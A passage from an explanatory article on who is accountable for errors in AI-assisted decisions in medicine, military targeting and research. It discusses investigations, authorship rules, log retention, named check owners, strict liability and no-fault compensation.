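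The Free Press Journal reports that investigators examined intelligence databases, satellite images, targeting records, communications and computer logs. But Admiral Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered the inquiry into his own command's strike. When more than 120 Democratic members of the House asked in March what part Maven had played, the Pentagon declined to answer publicly because the inquiry was still under way.

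In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the department's work on civilian harm. An inspector general sits outside the chain of command that planned a strike, so it is better placed to judge whether the department follows its own policies. But the office can only investigate and recommend, so it cannot discipline a commander or compensate a family.

### Research: a proof that nobody has understood

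The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says an AI system can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Human authors must agree to be accountable for all of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity. A co-author can meet this duty for an error they didn't cause and aren't to blame for.

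Marc Lackenby's group theory proof passes the tracing test because he understood it. Many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts may fail it, because possibly nobody has followed every step. Tracking is less of a problem for proofs that a formal checker has verified, if the formal statement is the right one. OpenAI published the manuscripts itself, so no journal's authorship rule applied. It still withdrew the three faulty ones, so an institution can correct an error that no individual author had promised to answer for.

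Editors ask authors to disclose their use of AI but have no reliable way to detect it, so enforcing authorship rules depends largely on honesty. A journal can correct or retract a paper, and an employer or funder can discipline its authors. Under US federal rules, research misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and honest error doesn't count. A scientist who believed a convincing but false AI-written argument would probably have her paper retracted but keep her job. Not reading the argument at all might be careless or even reckless, but it would be misconduct only if the paper also contained something fabricated, falsified or plagiarised.

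The rules make people answer for a paper's content but can't establish who had an idea first, as in the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system.

| | Medicine | Defence | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who formally decides | The clinician | The commander | The authors |
| Who could have known of the error | The clinician from the case, the maker from tests, the hospital from audits | Analysts, database staff and those who reviewed the target | The authors and referees, if they can follow the work |
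| Who can be sued or punished | The clinician, the hospital and sometimes the maker | Individuals under military or criminal law; victims can seldom sue the state | Authors, through retraction or discipline; lawsuits are rare |
| What record survives | The scan, the patient's notes and perhaps the software's log | Logs and target files, mostly secret | The paper, often with data or code, but seldom every prompt |

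### Possible remedies

A log can show what the software displayed, when a person responded and what they changed. Investigators need these records to tell whether the software made a bad recommendation or a person ignored a good one. But a log can't show whether the person who clicked "approve" understood the case. Logs may also be deleted too soon. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An interval cancer can appear two years after a screening, so a hospital that kept logs for only six months could have none left to examine. Researchers could keep prompts and model versions with their data with little extra work.

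Naming an owner for each check would address a different failure. At Minab, one person could have been responsible for confirming the age of the evidence and another for looking for signs of civilian use. Each would need access to the relevant records, enough time, and the authority to stop the strike. Without these, the owner is a "moral crumple zone", someone chosen in advance to take the blame for errors they could not prevent. An organisation could test whether owners have what they need by planting errors for them to catch.

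Strict liability makes a party pay for harm without proof that it was careless. It can move the cost to whoever is best able to prevent the harm. If the maker of a product pays a share s of the damage, it gains financially from a safety improvement when

s × (harm prevented) > cost of the improvement.

Suppose an improvement to a hospital's software would cost its maker €200,000 and prevent four injuries that would each cause €100,000 of damage. The improvement is worth making because it prevents €400,000 of damage. But if the maker pays for only a tenth of the damage, it saves €40,000 and has no financial reason to act. It would have a reason only if it paid for more than half. Making it pay for all of the damage would weaken the hospital's reason to check the software's output, so the hospital should still pay for some of it. Makers might also respond by having their software flag more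 healthy patients, unless false alarms cost them something too.

No-fault compensation pays the injured person without making her prove who was to blame. Sweden's patient insurance works roughly like this, covering avoidable injuries, including some wrong diagnoses, without proof of negligence. Such a scheme suits shared decisions because a patient doesn't have to work out whether the radiologist, the software or the workload caused the error. It could also make clinicians readier to report mistakes. But if every hospital and software maker pays the same premium, the careful ones subsidise the careless, so premiums should depend on their safety records.

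A state could set up a similar fund for civilians harmed in war, with payments that don't depend on finding a guilty officer. But paying should not allow the state to close the case. Relatives would still be owed the explanation that Sparrow describes, and an officer who had acted recklessly could still face trial.
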